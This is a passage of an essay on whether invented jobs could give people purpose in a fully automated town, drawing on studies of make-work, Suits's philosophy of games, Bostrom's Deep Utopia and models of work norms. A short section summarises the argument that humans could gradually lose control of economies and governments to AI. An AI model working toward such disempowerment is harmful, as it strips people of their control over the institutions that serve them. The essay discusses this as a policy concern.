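But keeping the books for imaginary chairs is meant to teach trainees real bookkeeping, which they hope to use in a job that somebody needs done. It may not help them get one. When the economists Bernd Fitzenberger and Robert Völter evaluated training for unemployed people in East Germany in the 1990s, they found no consistent gain in employment from practice firms. The permit-checker would be worse off than the trainees, because there would be no real office to practise for.

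By 2025, businesses in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Chengdu and several other Chinese cities were renting desks to people who wanted to look as if they had jobs. A day usually cost 30 to 50 yuan (about $4 to $7) and sometimes included lunch. More than 14% of young people in Chinese cities were unemployed at the time.

The owner of one such office, in Dongguan, told the BBC that about 40% of the customers were recent graduates, many of whom wanted photographs to prove to their universities that they had found a placement. Most of the rest were freelancers. One customer sent his parents photographs of the office, and they worried less about him afterwards. He also enjoyed being around the others and said it felt like working together as a group.

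At 30 yuan a day, a month of weekdays costs about 660 yuan, a considerable sum for someone with no salary. These customers were paying for a desk, other people and a respectable answer to the question of what they did all day. They do not seem to have wanted invented tasks, since most of them brought their own work, such as applying for jobs, writing online novels or learning to use AI. If the town's residents want the same things, the town could open the offices and leave out the permits.

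The respectable answer also depends on other people's ignorance. The photographs reassured the parents because the parents mistook the office for a real workplace, or at least did not ask. Everyone in the town knows what its offices are for, so the answer cannot rely on ignorance there.

### The society ladies' committees

Rich people who invent work for themselves are a closer match for the town's residents than refugees and unemployed graduates, who are short of money or prospects. Collier describes the sociologist Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in a Midwestern American city. The women lived on their husbands' money, and only one had a job. They spent much of their time on the boards of hospitals, the opera, the symphony and local charities, where they mainly raised money from other rich people.

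Most of the women enjoyed this work. It gave them responsibilities they could not have had in a paid profession without qualifications, and it left time for their families. About a third disliked it but thought they had to do it. They felt they ought to give something back for their position, and few of them seemed to care much whether their work achieved anything in particular. One, whom Ostrander calls Mrs Holt, said: "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying," and then looked embarrassed. Another admitted that much of what she did was "busy work".

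Mrs Holt's remark is the best evidence that a person can suspect her work is useless and still get something out of feeling useful. But it is one remark, and Ostrander thought it was a slip of the tongue. Mrs Holt's committees also raised money for institutions that people used, so she could believe in her usefulness on most days and doubt it on others. The permit-checker would be sure the work was useless, as were the students whose Lego figures were taken apart. Ariely and colleagues write that they made people more willing to work by placing a "thin veil" over the futility of the task. Mrs Holt had a similar veil, and she may have enjoyed her work partly because nobody made her face its possible futility.

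According to Ostrander, volunteering also set the women apart from people of lower rank, and they did not want the paid staff or the people they were helping to have much say in how things were run. A place on the opera board brings status because most people cannot have one, so a job that the town guarantees to every resident could not bring the same kind of status.

### What survives knowing the truth

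Some benefits of a job do not depend on anyone needing the result. A job at a simulated company can provide the same routine as one at a real company, and it can also provide companionship. It can get people out of the house and give them moderately demanding work, provided they still bother to do it properly once they know it makes no difference.

Protection from stigma is harder to classify. In the Chinese offices it required deceiving somebody, but it can apparently survive without deception in the Gulf states, where many citizens hold respectable government posts that are widely known to involve little work. Pensioners are also respected, although everyone knows that they produce nothing. Protection seems to depend on whether people accept the arrangement as a proper way for an adult to live. Turning up would protect the permit-checker without deceiving anyone if the town's residents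 respected one another for it, but not if they respected only useful work.

People probably lose the sense of contributing when their work is invented. Students wanted more pay to build figures that someone would take apart, and people labelled images less carefully when they expected their work to be thrown away. Dur and van Lent's survey results and the unpopularity of the textile workshop in Marienthal also suggest this. Mrs Holt is the only counterexample, and her case is ambiguous. The loss matters because, in the worked example based on Korinek and Juelfs's model, the same 28-hour job made the permit-checker better or worse off depending on how much of its value came from somebody needing it.

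The town could try to protect that sense by hiding the truth, as some employers presumably already do. This would raise ethical questions, and the deception would be hard to keep up when everyone knows what the machines can do.

### The missing experiment

No study described here gave people the same paid job for months and truthfully told some of them that nobody needed the results. Such an experiment would answer the question most directly, and it could take most of its design from the Rohingya study. One group would receive cash. A second would receive the same amount for a job that an organisation needed done. A third would do identical work for the same pay, but would be told from the start that the organisation had no use for it and was offering it only because some people like to have a job.

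If the third group did as well as the second, the town's voters would be right that the job matters more than its product. If it did no better than the people with only the cash, artificial jobs would work only while their holders believed in them. The most likely result is somewhere in between, and detecting it would take an expensive experiment. In the camps, the job raised the wellbeing index by about 0.15 more than cash alone. If knowing the truth halved that advantage, and participants varied as much as the Rohingya did, the researchers would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the loss. Hussam and colleagues had 415 people in the job and 165 in each of the other groups.

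A second difficulty, which is harder to solve with money, is that people who do useless work for a scientist are still helping the scientist. Ariely and colleagues point out that even their most futile tasks had a point, because the students knew they were helping with research. To avoid this, an ordinary employer, such as a town council, would have to run the scheme, and the workers would have to believe that the employer had no hidden reason for wanting the work.

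According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment and Cash Transfers on Psychosocial Wellbeing in Bangladesh*, the same researchers are running a larger experiment in the Rohingya camps that includes unpaid volunteering. It should show how much of the benefit depends on earning a wage, which could help explain whether people feel valuable to their families because of the money or the work. It would not show what happens when the volunteers know that nobody needs what they do.

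## Games and chosen goals in place of jobs

People already put a great deal of effort into things they know nobody needs, and they often pay to do it. A golfer may take a hundred strokes to get a ball into eighteen holes, removing it from each hole before playing the next. Golfers pay club fees to do this, whereas the Harvard students wanted extra money to keep building Lego figures that somebody took apart. If residents of the automated town could get from golf what they want from a job, the town would not need to invent jobs.

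### What makes golf a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits based a theory of the ideal life on games like golf. The hero of his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work, and dies in the winter. Suits argues that prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival, and that they try to eliminate the need for such sacrifices. Work that succeeded completely would therefore make itself unnecessary, and people would need another purpose.

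Suits thought games would provide that reason. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In the book chapter *Building a Post-work Utopia*, Danaher (2017) uses golf to explain the three parts of this definition.

1. **Goal.** Players try to bring about something that makes sense apart from the game. In golf, they try to get a small ball into a hole.
2. **Rules.** The rules forbid the easiest way of doing it. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
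3. **Attitude.** Players accept the rules because there would be no game without them.

By this definition, the permit-checker's job is nearly a game. The goal is to have checked permits, and the council's rule requiring a human checker excludes the easy method of letting the program do it. But a permit-checker who puts up with the rule for the wage lacks the attitude the definition requires. Someone who checked permits by hand for pleasure would be playing, perhaps without realising it. *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) describes a businessman, invented by Suits, who discovers that he has been keeping a weaker competitor in business, at the expense of his own profits, because he enjoys the contest.

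The same activity can be make-work for one person and a game for another. Railway unions kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which need no stoking, to protect their members' pay. On preserved steam railways, volunteers shovel coal unpaid at weekends.

### The carpenters who forgot

In Suits's Utopia, thought-controlled machines supply mansions and yachts on request, medicine has cured every psychological disorder, and people already know everything there is to know. After they tire of travelling and lounging on beaches, some of them build houses by hand for the challenge. Others do scientific research, although they could look up the answers. Suits counts both activities as playing games, because people in Utopia never have to overcome an obstacle.

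Suits did not expect the change to be easy. According to Yorke, he wrote in an unpublished sequel that people would at first need to act out their old jobs as "occupational methadone", to ease their withdrawal from work. This would be a temporary make-work scheme. Suits thought those who learned absorbing new games would then be happy and the rest would die out. This seems too gloomy, since most people who choose to retire are content, but Suits was imagining a whole population that stopped work at once.

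The book ends with a more serious worry, in a passage Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. Some people in Utopia decide that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are worth more than houses built by computers, and eventually they ban the computers' houses. Over time, everyone comes to believe that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and games are once again just a way to pass the time between them.

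The ban is simulated scarcity whose origin people have forgotten. Vossen (2020) describes Suits's worry as a choice between oblivion and delusion, since people can either see that their work is a game and lose the will to live, or mistake it for real work. In another unpublished piece that Yorke discusses, the bored inhabitants of a golden age adopt unnecessary rules to occupy themselves. Their descendants forget that the rules were a choice, work hard to abolish scarcity, succeed, and become bored again. Mitchell reads the ending of *The Grasshopper* less literally, as a reminder that people decide for themselves what counts as serious work and what counts as play, and could decide differently.

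The weak point in Suits's story is its first step. Golfers know that golf is a game and do not despair, and most don't despair even after they retire. Suits could reply that retired golfers also have grandchildren to look after, illnesses to cope with and elections to vote in, so their lives are not made up entirely of games. But the same would be true of people in the automated town, where machines would do only the work.

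People who once believed their work was necessary would probably find the change harder. A carpenter who thinks she is housing families and then learns that machines would have housed them anyway loses the belief that people needed her work, which a hobbyist never had. Suits's worry therefore applies more strongly to the first generation without necessary work, and to any town that invents jobs and hides the fact.

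### When hobbies lose their point too

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes two problems. One is "shallow redundancy", in which machines take over people's jobs. Bostrom thinks a society could solve this by developing a leisure culture and educating people for hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts.

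In "deep redundancy", much of that leisure also loses its point. Many people run to keep fit or take evening classes to learn Italian. They would no longer need to if tiny machines could condition the body during sleep and a brain-editing procedure could install Italian in an afternoon. People who run because they like running could carry on. But if they run for the feeling, Bostrom's argument applies to them too, because a sufficiently advanced technology could produce the feeling without the run.

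Bostrom answers with what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence" against futility.

1. **Pleasure.** People could feel far better than anyone does now, and without the harm that drugs do.
2. **Texture of experience.** People could also have experiences worth having for what they are about. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of reading great literature with the taste of a great critic, which technology might supply.
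3. **Activity for its own sake.** Smith mentions building sandcastles, watching birds and engaging in witty banter.
4. **Artificial purpose.** People can adopt a goal, such as climbing Everest, in order to have something to strive for.
5. **Social and cultural entanglement.** People have ties to others that call for something from them personally, such as a gift made by hand.

Activities, artificial purposes and ties to others come closer to replacing a job than pleasure and rich experiences do, because they give people something to do, while pleasure and rich experiences can be enjoyed passively.

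The economist Robin Hanson doubts that these answers would satisfy most people. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that Bostrom writes for people with the values of present-day Western academics and says little to anyone who cares most about honour, conquest or having many descendants. Hanson also expects values to change a great deal. This is a fair warning about the distant future, but the town is only decades away, and most of its residents would have grown up with values much like ours.

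### How a chosen goal can bind

Machines can make a goal pointless only if it doesn't matter who achieves it. A helicopter is a better way to reach the top of Everest if a climber only wants to be there, but no machine can achieve the goal of climbing it unaided on the climber's behalf. People kept playing chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997 because they wanted to win games themselves, not just to see good moves.

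A person who chooses their own goal can drop it as soon as pursuing it becomes unpleasant. One of Bostrom's solutions is to have someone else depend on the goal being met. Astral Codex Ten describes an example in which one person pledges to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, using technology to make the sadness real if necessary. The climb then matters to someone other than the climber. The first person agrees to this because it helps the climber by giving them a purpose.

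The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and it is simulated scarcity on a very small scale, since one person creates a need so that another has something to do. Unlike the residents in Suits's story, both people know this and have agreed to it. A more natural version is a sporting competition that a whole community cares about. A Sunday football team works similarly on a smaller scale, since a goalkeeper who doesn't turn up spoils the game for the other ten players.

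A robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur in place of a believer, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. Nobody invented these commitments to keep people busy, which makes them more convincing than the pledge, but they take up only a small part of most people's week.

Bostrom also briefly mentions zones where the all-powerful machines would not operate, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. The blog's reviewer asks what should happen if the climber calls for help. Sending rescuers would make the danger less real, but withholding them would let someone die who had changed their mind. Most people would probably be satisfied with a danger that allows for rescue, since climbers who carry a radio do not usually think it spoils the climb. According to Yorke, Suits allows for something similar, because people in his Utopia can choose to stop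 using the machines and go back to necessary work.

Another objection is that technology could ruin the games themselves. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical world that fully understands genes and training, where a computer can predict a year ahead exactly how much each weightlifter will lift. The winner would be whoever had the best genes and never missed a training session. This would damage competitive weightlifting, and on Suits's view an activity is not a game if its outcome is known beforehand. But most players could choose not to look at the forecast, as people now avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded.

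### If nothing depends on it

The philosopher John Danaher defends a future built around games. He follows Thaddeus Metz, another philosopher, in holding that people's lives gain meaning when their own actions help to produce what is good, true or beautiful. Machines that cure diseases and make discoveries leave everyone better off, but they break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. Games still give people something to achieve, and Danaher borrows two arguments for their value from the philosopher Thomas Hurka.

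Hurka compares achievement with knowledge. Knowing Newton's law of gravity is worth more than knowing a list of separate facts about falling objects, because the law connects them. He thinks reaching a goal through many steps that depend on one another is likewise worth more than reaching it easily. A chess player who gives up a knight to open a line of attack and wins twelve moves later has reached a goal in this way. Game designers can make the chain of steps as long and intricate as they like, which they can't do with real problems.

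The other argument comes from Aristotle, who ranked activities that are complete in themselves above those done only for a result. An activity that matters only for its result is never worth more than that result. Games are unusual because they aim at a result that is worth nothing. For example, nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, so any value golf has must lie in playing it.

Hurka nevertheless considers games a lesser good. A surgeon who saves a patient with a difficult operation and a player who completes an equally difficult one in a simulator have both achieved something, but the surgeon has also saved a life. Shelly Kagan, whom Yorke quotes, similarly doubts that games are "a rich enough diet" to make life in Suits's Utopia worth living.

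Danaher once agreed, but in the 2017 chapter he replies that goals such as curing the sick and discovering the truth matter only because people are sick and ignorant. He argues that a world without sickness or ignorance would not be worse for lacking the chance to fight them. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he develops the case at length, and prefers a life of games and other virtual pursuits to one in which people merge with machines to stay useful.

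The reply shows that nobody should want diseases back so that surgeons have something to do. But the surgeon may still have lost something, because she can be glad that her patients are well and also miss being needed. As a consolation, Bostrom suggests that people can also give their lives meaning by loving and appreciating what is good, whether or not they produce it. Hammerton finds this plausible, but points out that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh such gains against the loss.

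The objection does not support artificial jobs over games, because nothing depends on the permit-checker's work either. For work to matter, something bad has to happen when nobody does it. The town could arrange that by switching off the software, so that an unchecked permit could lead to an unsafe building. But that would endanger people to give the permit-checker a purpose, whereas the pledge about Everest makes only one volunteer sad.

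### Games and make-work jobs compared

A game requires consent by definition. Yorke quotes the historian Johan Huizinga, who wrote that "play to order is no longer play". If the council made golf compulsory, it would have created another job. Paying people to play would probably do the same, since Suits thought that professionals who play for money are working. People can also consent to a make-work job, but their consent is less free if, as in the example based on Korinek and Juelfs's model, the town withholds most of their income to get them to attend.

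Games also do not depend on anyone hiding the truth. Golfers lose nothing by knowing that nobody needs the ball in the hole. A permit-checker who knows that nobody needs the permits may stop taking care, as some of the people who labelled medical images did. Suits used the word "trifler" for someone who follows the rules of a game without trying to achieve its goal. A chess club does not have to keep triflers as members, but a council that employs people for their own good would have to keep paying them.

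A game is easier to leave than an invented job, because a golfer who gives up loses only the golf, while a permit-checker also loses a wage. This freedom helps people who know what they want, but it is a drawback for those who benefit from having to turn up. Team games fall in between, because a goalkeeper can leave at the end of the season but until then has ten teammates relying on them to play.

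Jobs currently give people more status than games do. Danaher cites the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, who list four things besides money that people get from work: excellence, community, social contribution and status. Games provide excellence at least as well as most jobs, and clubs provide community. Games contribute little to society apart from the pleasure they give spectators and teammates. Good players have the respect of other players, and because there are many games, more people can be good at something than if everyone competed on one scale. But as long as people expect healthy adults to have jobs, strangers will think better of a 40-year-old permit-checker than of someone the same age who plays chess all day.

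Games help least those people who do not set their own goals. The Rohingya refugees and the unemployed villagers of Marienthal organised little for themselves, though they were also poor. Suits thought people should start inventing marvellous games now, so that the games would be ready when Utopia arrived. Yorke answers that we cannot design games for people whose lives would be so different from ours. But the town's residents would be much like us, and many would need an organiser more than a new game. The town could pay for pitches, workshops, coaches and fixture lists, and for someone to telephone members who stop coming. It could even offer permit-checking as an unpaid club, with a notice that a program has already checked the permits, to find out how many people wanted the work itself.

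## Would a system of artificial work last?

If the town ran permit-checking as an unpaid club, perhaps few people would come. The offices would stay full only while somebody paid for them and most residents still felt that decent adults go to work.

### Who can afford unneeded staff

Suppose two factories make the same shoes. Each spends £1 million a year on machines and materials, but one also pays £200,000 to ten people it doesn't need. The other can charge a sixth less than its rival's break-even price and still cover its costs. If better machines cut the £1 million to £100,000, the unneeded staff account for two thirds of their employer's costs. The more a business automates, the harder it is to keep them and still compete on price.

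A monopoly could keep ten extra workers, though its owners would usually rather have the money. A law could also make every shoe factory hire ten extra people. The factories would then charge more, and customers would pay for the jobs. But the law would apply only to factories inside the country, so imported shoes would undercut theirs unless the government taxed imports too.

The communist states of eastern Europe kept unneeded workers employed for decades in roughly this way. Governments covered firms' losses, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a "soft budget constraint", so managers had little reason to dismiss anyone. In July 1990 East Germany adopted the West German mark, and its factories had to compete with western ones. Employment fell by about a third within a few years. Many useful jobs were lost because the exchange rate made East German goods too expensive, but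 the overstaffed factories could not have survived the open border anyway.

A town council could avoid the problem by employing people itself and paying them from taxes on machines or land. Competition between states might still end these jobs, as competition between firms does, depending on how much more they cost than the alternative. If the town would otherwise pay a permit-checker the same £30,000 a year to stay at home, the only extra cost of the job is, say, £5,000 for a desk, a bus and a supervisor, which a rich country could afford indefinitely.

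Jobs that hold up the machines are far more expensive. If a person must recheck each permit before building can start, the whole town builds more slowly. A country that grows at 3% a year will be about 60% richer after fifty years than one that started equally rich and grew at 2%. Even so, countries rarely cease to exist because they are poorer than their neighbours. Competition between them works slowly unless they are at war or their factories and investors can easily move, so it would probably push a government towards jobs that harmlessly duplicate work before it ended artificial work altogether.

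In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose control of economies and governments as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, so a law protecting human jobs would face increasingly rich opponents. They also argue that customs that badly weaken a society have tended to disappear when that society lost out to others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause would give defenders of artificial jobs more time, but it would also leave more necessary work for people to do.

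### When the shame of not working fades

Money is only part of the reason people would take artificial jobs. *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1999) models a society in which people feel they ought to live off their own work, and feel this more strongly when more people do so. Such a society can settle into either of two stable states, one where most people work and one where most live on transfers.

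In a simple model, 100 people receive the same income whether or not they work. Twenty like working, sixty dislike it by 5 points and twenty dislike it by 12. Social pressure to work, in points, is 10 times the share of people working, and people work if the pressure exceeds their dislike.

| People working | Pressure | Who wants to work | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | The 20 who like it and the 60 who mildly dislike it | Stays at 80 |
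| 60 | 6 | The same 80 | Returns to 80 |
| 45 | 4.5 | Only the 20 who like it | Falls to 20 |
| 20 | 2 | Only the 20 who like it | Stays at 20 |

A short recession that puts twenty people out of work does no lasting damage, because they still want to go back. One that puts thirty-five out of work pushes the number working below fifty, and the sixty stop wanting jobs. They stay out even when jobs are available again, because the pressure is now only 2. To reverse this, more than thirty of them would have to go back at once, or the town would have to offer each of them a bonus worth more than 3. It could withdraw the bonus once most people were working again.

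If the sixty value the wage for turning up at more than 3, they will work even when hardly anyone else does, and the slide can't happen. As people grow richer, the same wage is worth less to them, and once its value falls below 3 the offices depend on social pressure. Nobody would notice the change while 80 people were still working.

The sudden collapse depends on sixty people feeling exactly the same way about work. If people's feelings were spread evenly, from a liking for work of 4 to a dislike of 12, about 67 would work. If a shock cut that number to 45, it would climb back to 67. Jacobs found that workers differed widely in what they would accept to leave their jobs, which makes a sudden collapse less likely. But those workers answered while nearly everyone around them had a job, so some of their attachment to work may come from social pressure.

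In a follow-up, *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (2002), the same three economists let the norm lag behind behaviour. One interpretation is that people form their attitude to work in childhood, from what the adults around them do. Voters choose the level of benefits, and workers' taxes pay for them. In one example, a job-seeker has a 20% risk of unemployment, almost everyone looks for work, and about 21% of people live on benefits. The risk then rises to 23%. Since attitudes haven't yet changed, voters can raise benefits without many people giving up work, and they do. The next generation grows up among more claimants and feels less shame about claiming, and over successive elections the share on benefits rises to about 43%. By then roughly a quarter of people no longer look for a job, and the norm has almost vanished. It does not recover when the risk of unemployment returns to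 20%.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. In the model, benefits fall to a fifth of the wage as fewer people pay for them, which keeps some people working. The town would lack this pressure to work, because its incomes come from machines and would not fall as more people stayed at home. Parents would also have less reason to raise their children to want jobs that nobody needed done.

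Attitudes to joblessness seem to respond to how many people are out of work, since unemployed people in Britain suffered less when others around them were unemployed too. Chan and colleagues expect attitudes to change slowly, particularly if AI takes only some people's jobs, because those still employed would go on setting the standard. Uneven automation would therefore help to keep the town's offices full for a while, by making people who stayed at home feel worse.

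### What voters want

Voters would probably support the jobs at first. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work, and 67% said that people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that respondents preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. Young people and non-voters were the keenest on pursuing their own interests instead of working, but fewer than 30% of them welcomed the chance. People who had voted Democrat in both 2020 and 2024 were more inclined towards a basic income than other respondents.

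The pollster's own slides, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), report a later survey on what the government should prioritise for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Creating well-paid jobs for them was the choice of 54%, while 17% chose giving people money. Supporters of both parties preferred jobs by a wide margin. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls the slides a Democratic messaging document, and the last slide does test which messages help Democrats. The survey's wording also favours jobs, because it contrasts "good-paying jobs" with money for "basic needs".

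Other polls suggest that most Americans would accept a basic income but would prefer a job. When Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked about each policy separately, with a tax on AI companies paying for it, 74% backed a job-creation programme and 59% a basic income. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reports a Heartland/Rasmussen poll in which 62% of voters, including 60% of conservatives, supported a basic income funded by technology companies. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) summarises earlier research in which workers at risk from automation tended to want compensation but did not necessarily want more spending on things like training.

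None of these polls asked about jobs that nobody needs. Ramamurti recommends a guarantee that puts people into "societally productive work", and respondents presumably had something similar in mind. Support for a job guarantee could fall quickly once people learned that the jobs consisted of unnecessary tasks, such as rechecking permits.

Politicians have another reason to prefer jobs. Benefits have not stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to right-wing populists, and Jacobs suggests this is because benefits do not replace the purpose and standing those workers lost. In that survey, when people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status reacted more strongly than others and became more likely to think the political system was "rigged". A government that feared those voters might keep paying for artificial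 jobs long after economists had advised against it.

The people who run the programme would defend it too. Supervisors, trainers and landlords would each lose a great deal if it closed, while each taxpayer would save only a little. Officials can also use the jobs to win votes. The US Congress passed the Hatch Act, which restricted political activity by federal employees, after allegations that officials had used WPA jobs in this way in the 1938 elections. Closing the programme is harder still where most voters hold such jobs. In France in 1848, by contrast, most voters lived far from the Paris workshops and paid for them. Saudi Arabia's quick reversal of its cuts to public pay suggests that even a government without competitive elections can find such cuts difficult.

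### Workers who cannot strike

These supporters might keep the offices open, but they could not guarantee the workers good terms. When New York's refuse collectors went on strike in February 1968, rubbish piled up in the streets for nine days, and they won a pay rise. If the permit-checkers went on strike, the program would go on checking permits, so the strike would put no pressure on the council.

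Kulveit and colleagues think that much of what governments do for citizens rests on this kind of dependence. States have had reasons to educate people and give them political rights because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. A state funded by taxes from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

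The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens, which shows that rulers who do not need people's labour may still pay for their loyalty. But they can also reduce this spending. Chan and colleagues report that when Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities and people objected, the authorities often responded with repression.

They find a similar weakness in people who depend on a spouse. Women with their own earnings are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because the women had given up years of paid work. Dependent people may live well for decades and only find out how weak their position is when the arrangement ends.

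Pensioners are the best counterexample. They cannot strike, yet democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. In most years since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. So a town that held fair elections might protect its permit-checkers for a long time. But the permit-checkers would lack the allies pensioners have in younger workers, who expect to draw a pension themselves and whose taxes the state needs. There has not yet been a democracy in which hardly any voters were needed for anything except their votes.

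People on a basic income would depend on the state just as much, but a job also puts them under a supervisor who can dismiss one troublesome person. To cut a basic income, a government has to cut it for everyone or change the law. Citizens would be safer if each of them owned a share of the machines, and the largest group in Ramamurti's poll wanted every citizen to own an equal share. But people with a secure income could also turn down paid work checking permits, so the town can protect its residents from dependence only by giving up its main way of getting them to the office.

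### Jobs that everyone knows are unneeded

Workers in the communist states joked that they pretended to work while the state pretended to pay them. Their cynicism did not bring the system down, because they needed the wage and had nowhere else to go. Residents of the town would not need the wage, so what they and their neighbours thought of the work would matter more.

Some work survives for centuries even though everyone knows it is unnecessary. Before the monarch opens a session of the British Parliament, the Yeomen of the Guard search the cellars for explosives to commemorate the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, although the police have already searched the building. Like the permit-checker, the Yeomen repeat a check that has already been done, and hardly anyone objects. But the search involves a few people on one day, nobody claims that it keeps Parliament safe, and a place in the Yeomen is a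 rare honour. A scheme that gave every resident a job would have none of these advantages.

Priesthoods are a weaker precedent, because believers think the work is necessary. In late medieval England, gifts and bequests paid for thousands of priests to sing masses for the souls of the dead. In 1547 a Protestant government that rejected the doctrine behind the masses closed the chapels and took their property. The Crown also wanted the money, and the loss of belief made it much easier to take.

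Royal courts supported many people with little to do, and ridicule eventually helped to reduce their number. In 1780 the politician Edmund Burke told the House of Commons that an earlier attempt to cut the cost of the royal kitchens had failed because the king's turnspit, whose job was to turn the roasting meat, was a member of parliament. Two years later, during an expensive war, Parliament abolished many such posts. Similarly, American railways campaigned for years against "featherbedding", their name for keeping unneeded staff, and in 1963 a federal arbitration board let them remove most of the firemen from freight diesels. But the WPA lasted several years despite jokes about boondoggling, probably because its workers were poor and produced visible results such as bridges.

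In these cases ridicule did the most harm when someone else was paying and wanted to stop. In the town it could also weaken the norm of working. People press a neighbour to work because they think work is a contribution, and they may not bother if they think it is a charade. Suppose that knowing it is a charade reduces the pressure from 10 times the share working to 6 times. With 80 people working, the pressure would be 4.8, just below the 5 needed to keep the sixty at work, so the offices would empty even without a recession.

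### How long the offices might stay open

An artificial job can last indefinitely if it is cheap, does not slow the machines down, and is paid for from income that competitors cannot take away, such as oil revenue or a tax on land. It also helps if the work is openly ceremonial and few people do it. A system that employs most adults could meet the financial conditions, but it would still need a strong social norm that people should work, or wages that people felt they could not do without. The Gulf states have kept such a system going for decades with good wages, and reformed it when money ran short.

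The system would be unstable if private firms had to pay for it in open competition, or if residents had secure incomes and only slightly liked the work. A well-publicised joke about the work or a long recession might then be enough to make people leave, and they would not come back if the offices later reopened.

The town falls between these cases. Its first residents grew up when adults needed jobs, and many of them would probably keep going to work until they retired, out of habit and because they cared what their neighbours thought. Their children would grow up knowing that the permits didn't need checking. Unless the council found useful work for them or made the wage hard to refuse, the system would probably last about a generation.

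## Would it be a good way to live?

Even if the town's offices stayed open for only one generation, the people in them would spend most of their working lives there. Susskind (2023) points out in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* that a society with too little work has to find ways to give people both an income and meaning. A basic income and a job guarantee solve the income problem about equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether people get meaning from jobs and whether they could find it elsewhere. The town's machines have already solved the income problem, so the case for the offices depends on what they do for people's lives.

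### What people might gain

Artificial jobs might protect people who cope badly with free time. *The Point*, an American magazine, quotes Keynes's worry that "the ordinary person, with no special talents" would find it very hard to fill the time. In *After Work*, a chapter of *No More Work*, Livingston (2016) describes asking almost 200 people, from morticians to stock traders, why they wanted to work. They wanted a reason to get out of bed, and none said it was just for the money. A New York building superintendent said he had rent to pay, but also that it felt good to have something to get done and that people could not do without him. The permit-checker also has something to get done, but nobody needs the work.

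In *The problem with “post-work”*, the philosopher Jeff Noonan (2019) argues that people need to be needed, and that they become real to one another through what they contribute. Labour in the broad sense, which includes raising children and growing food, has met this need because it was necessary. If people no longer had to do one thing rather than another, Noonan expects an "existential crisis" in which they would stop caring about anything and their relationships would lose their meaning. This is a good argument for keeping human nurses and teachers, but it counts against the permit-checker's job, which nobody needs. The end of jobs alone would also not cause Noonan's crisis, since the town's children would still need parents and its residents would still need friends.

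Some people certainly need a routine more than a purpose, but the town could give them a routine without employing everybody else.

Jobs might also spread standing more evenly than leisure does. In a society of leisure, admiration would probably go to athletes, musicians and the well connected, and most people are none of these. With invented jobs, a permit-checker could gain some standing just by turning up. Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, doubts that guaranteed jobs can do this, because other people may see them as handouts. Desmond cites studies of preferential hiring in which beneficiaries thought less of themselves and other people presumed they were incompetent, but admits that applying these results to guaranteed jobs is conjecture. Desmond also reports two replies from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, that a guaranteed job is still a better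 source of self-esteem than no job and that people judge workers more by what they do than by how they were hired. The second reply would help a gardener more than a permit-checker, because gardening is more obviously useful.

The offices could still have a more modest benefit, since nobody would need to feel ashamed of working in one if nearly everyone did. A universal income could remove the shame just as well once people stopped expecting adults to have jobs, and it would not divide them into permit-checkers and supervisors.

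How soon they would stop expecting it depends on how much of the link between work and meaning is custom. Susskind thinks most of it is. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan or tradesman ignoble, and Thebes barred anyone from office who had been in trade in the previous ten years. Today, when researchers asked adults in seventeen rich countries what gave their lives meaning, 25% mentioned their occupation, and work was among the three most common topics in twelve of the countries. Susskind concludes that work is enough to give some people meaning, but that nobody has shown that meaning requires it. Evidence from societies organised around jobs may also be a poor guide to one that is not.

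The ancient examples show that people can be respected without a trade, but not that a whole population can do without duties. The citizens who despised trade had slaves to work for them, and they had wars to fight and cities to govern. Customs can evidently change, but the change might be painful for people who have already built their lives around work.

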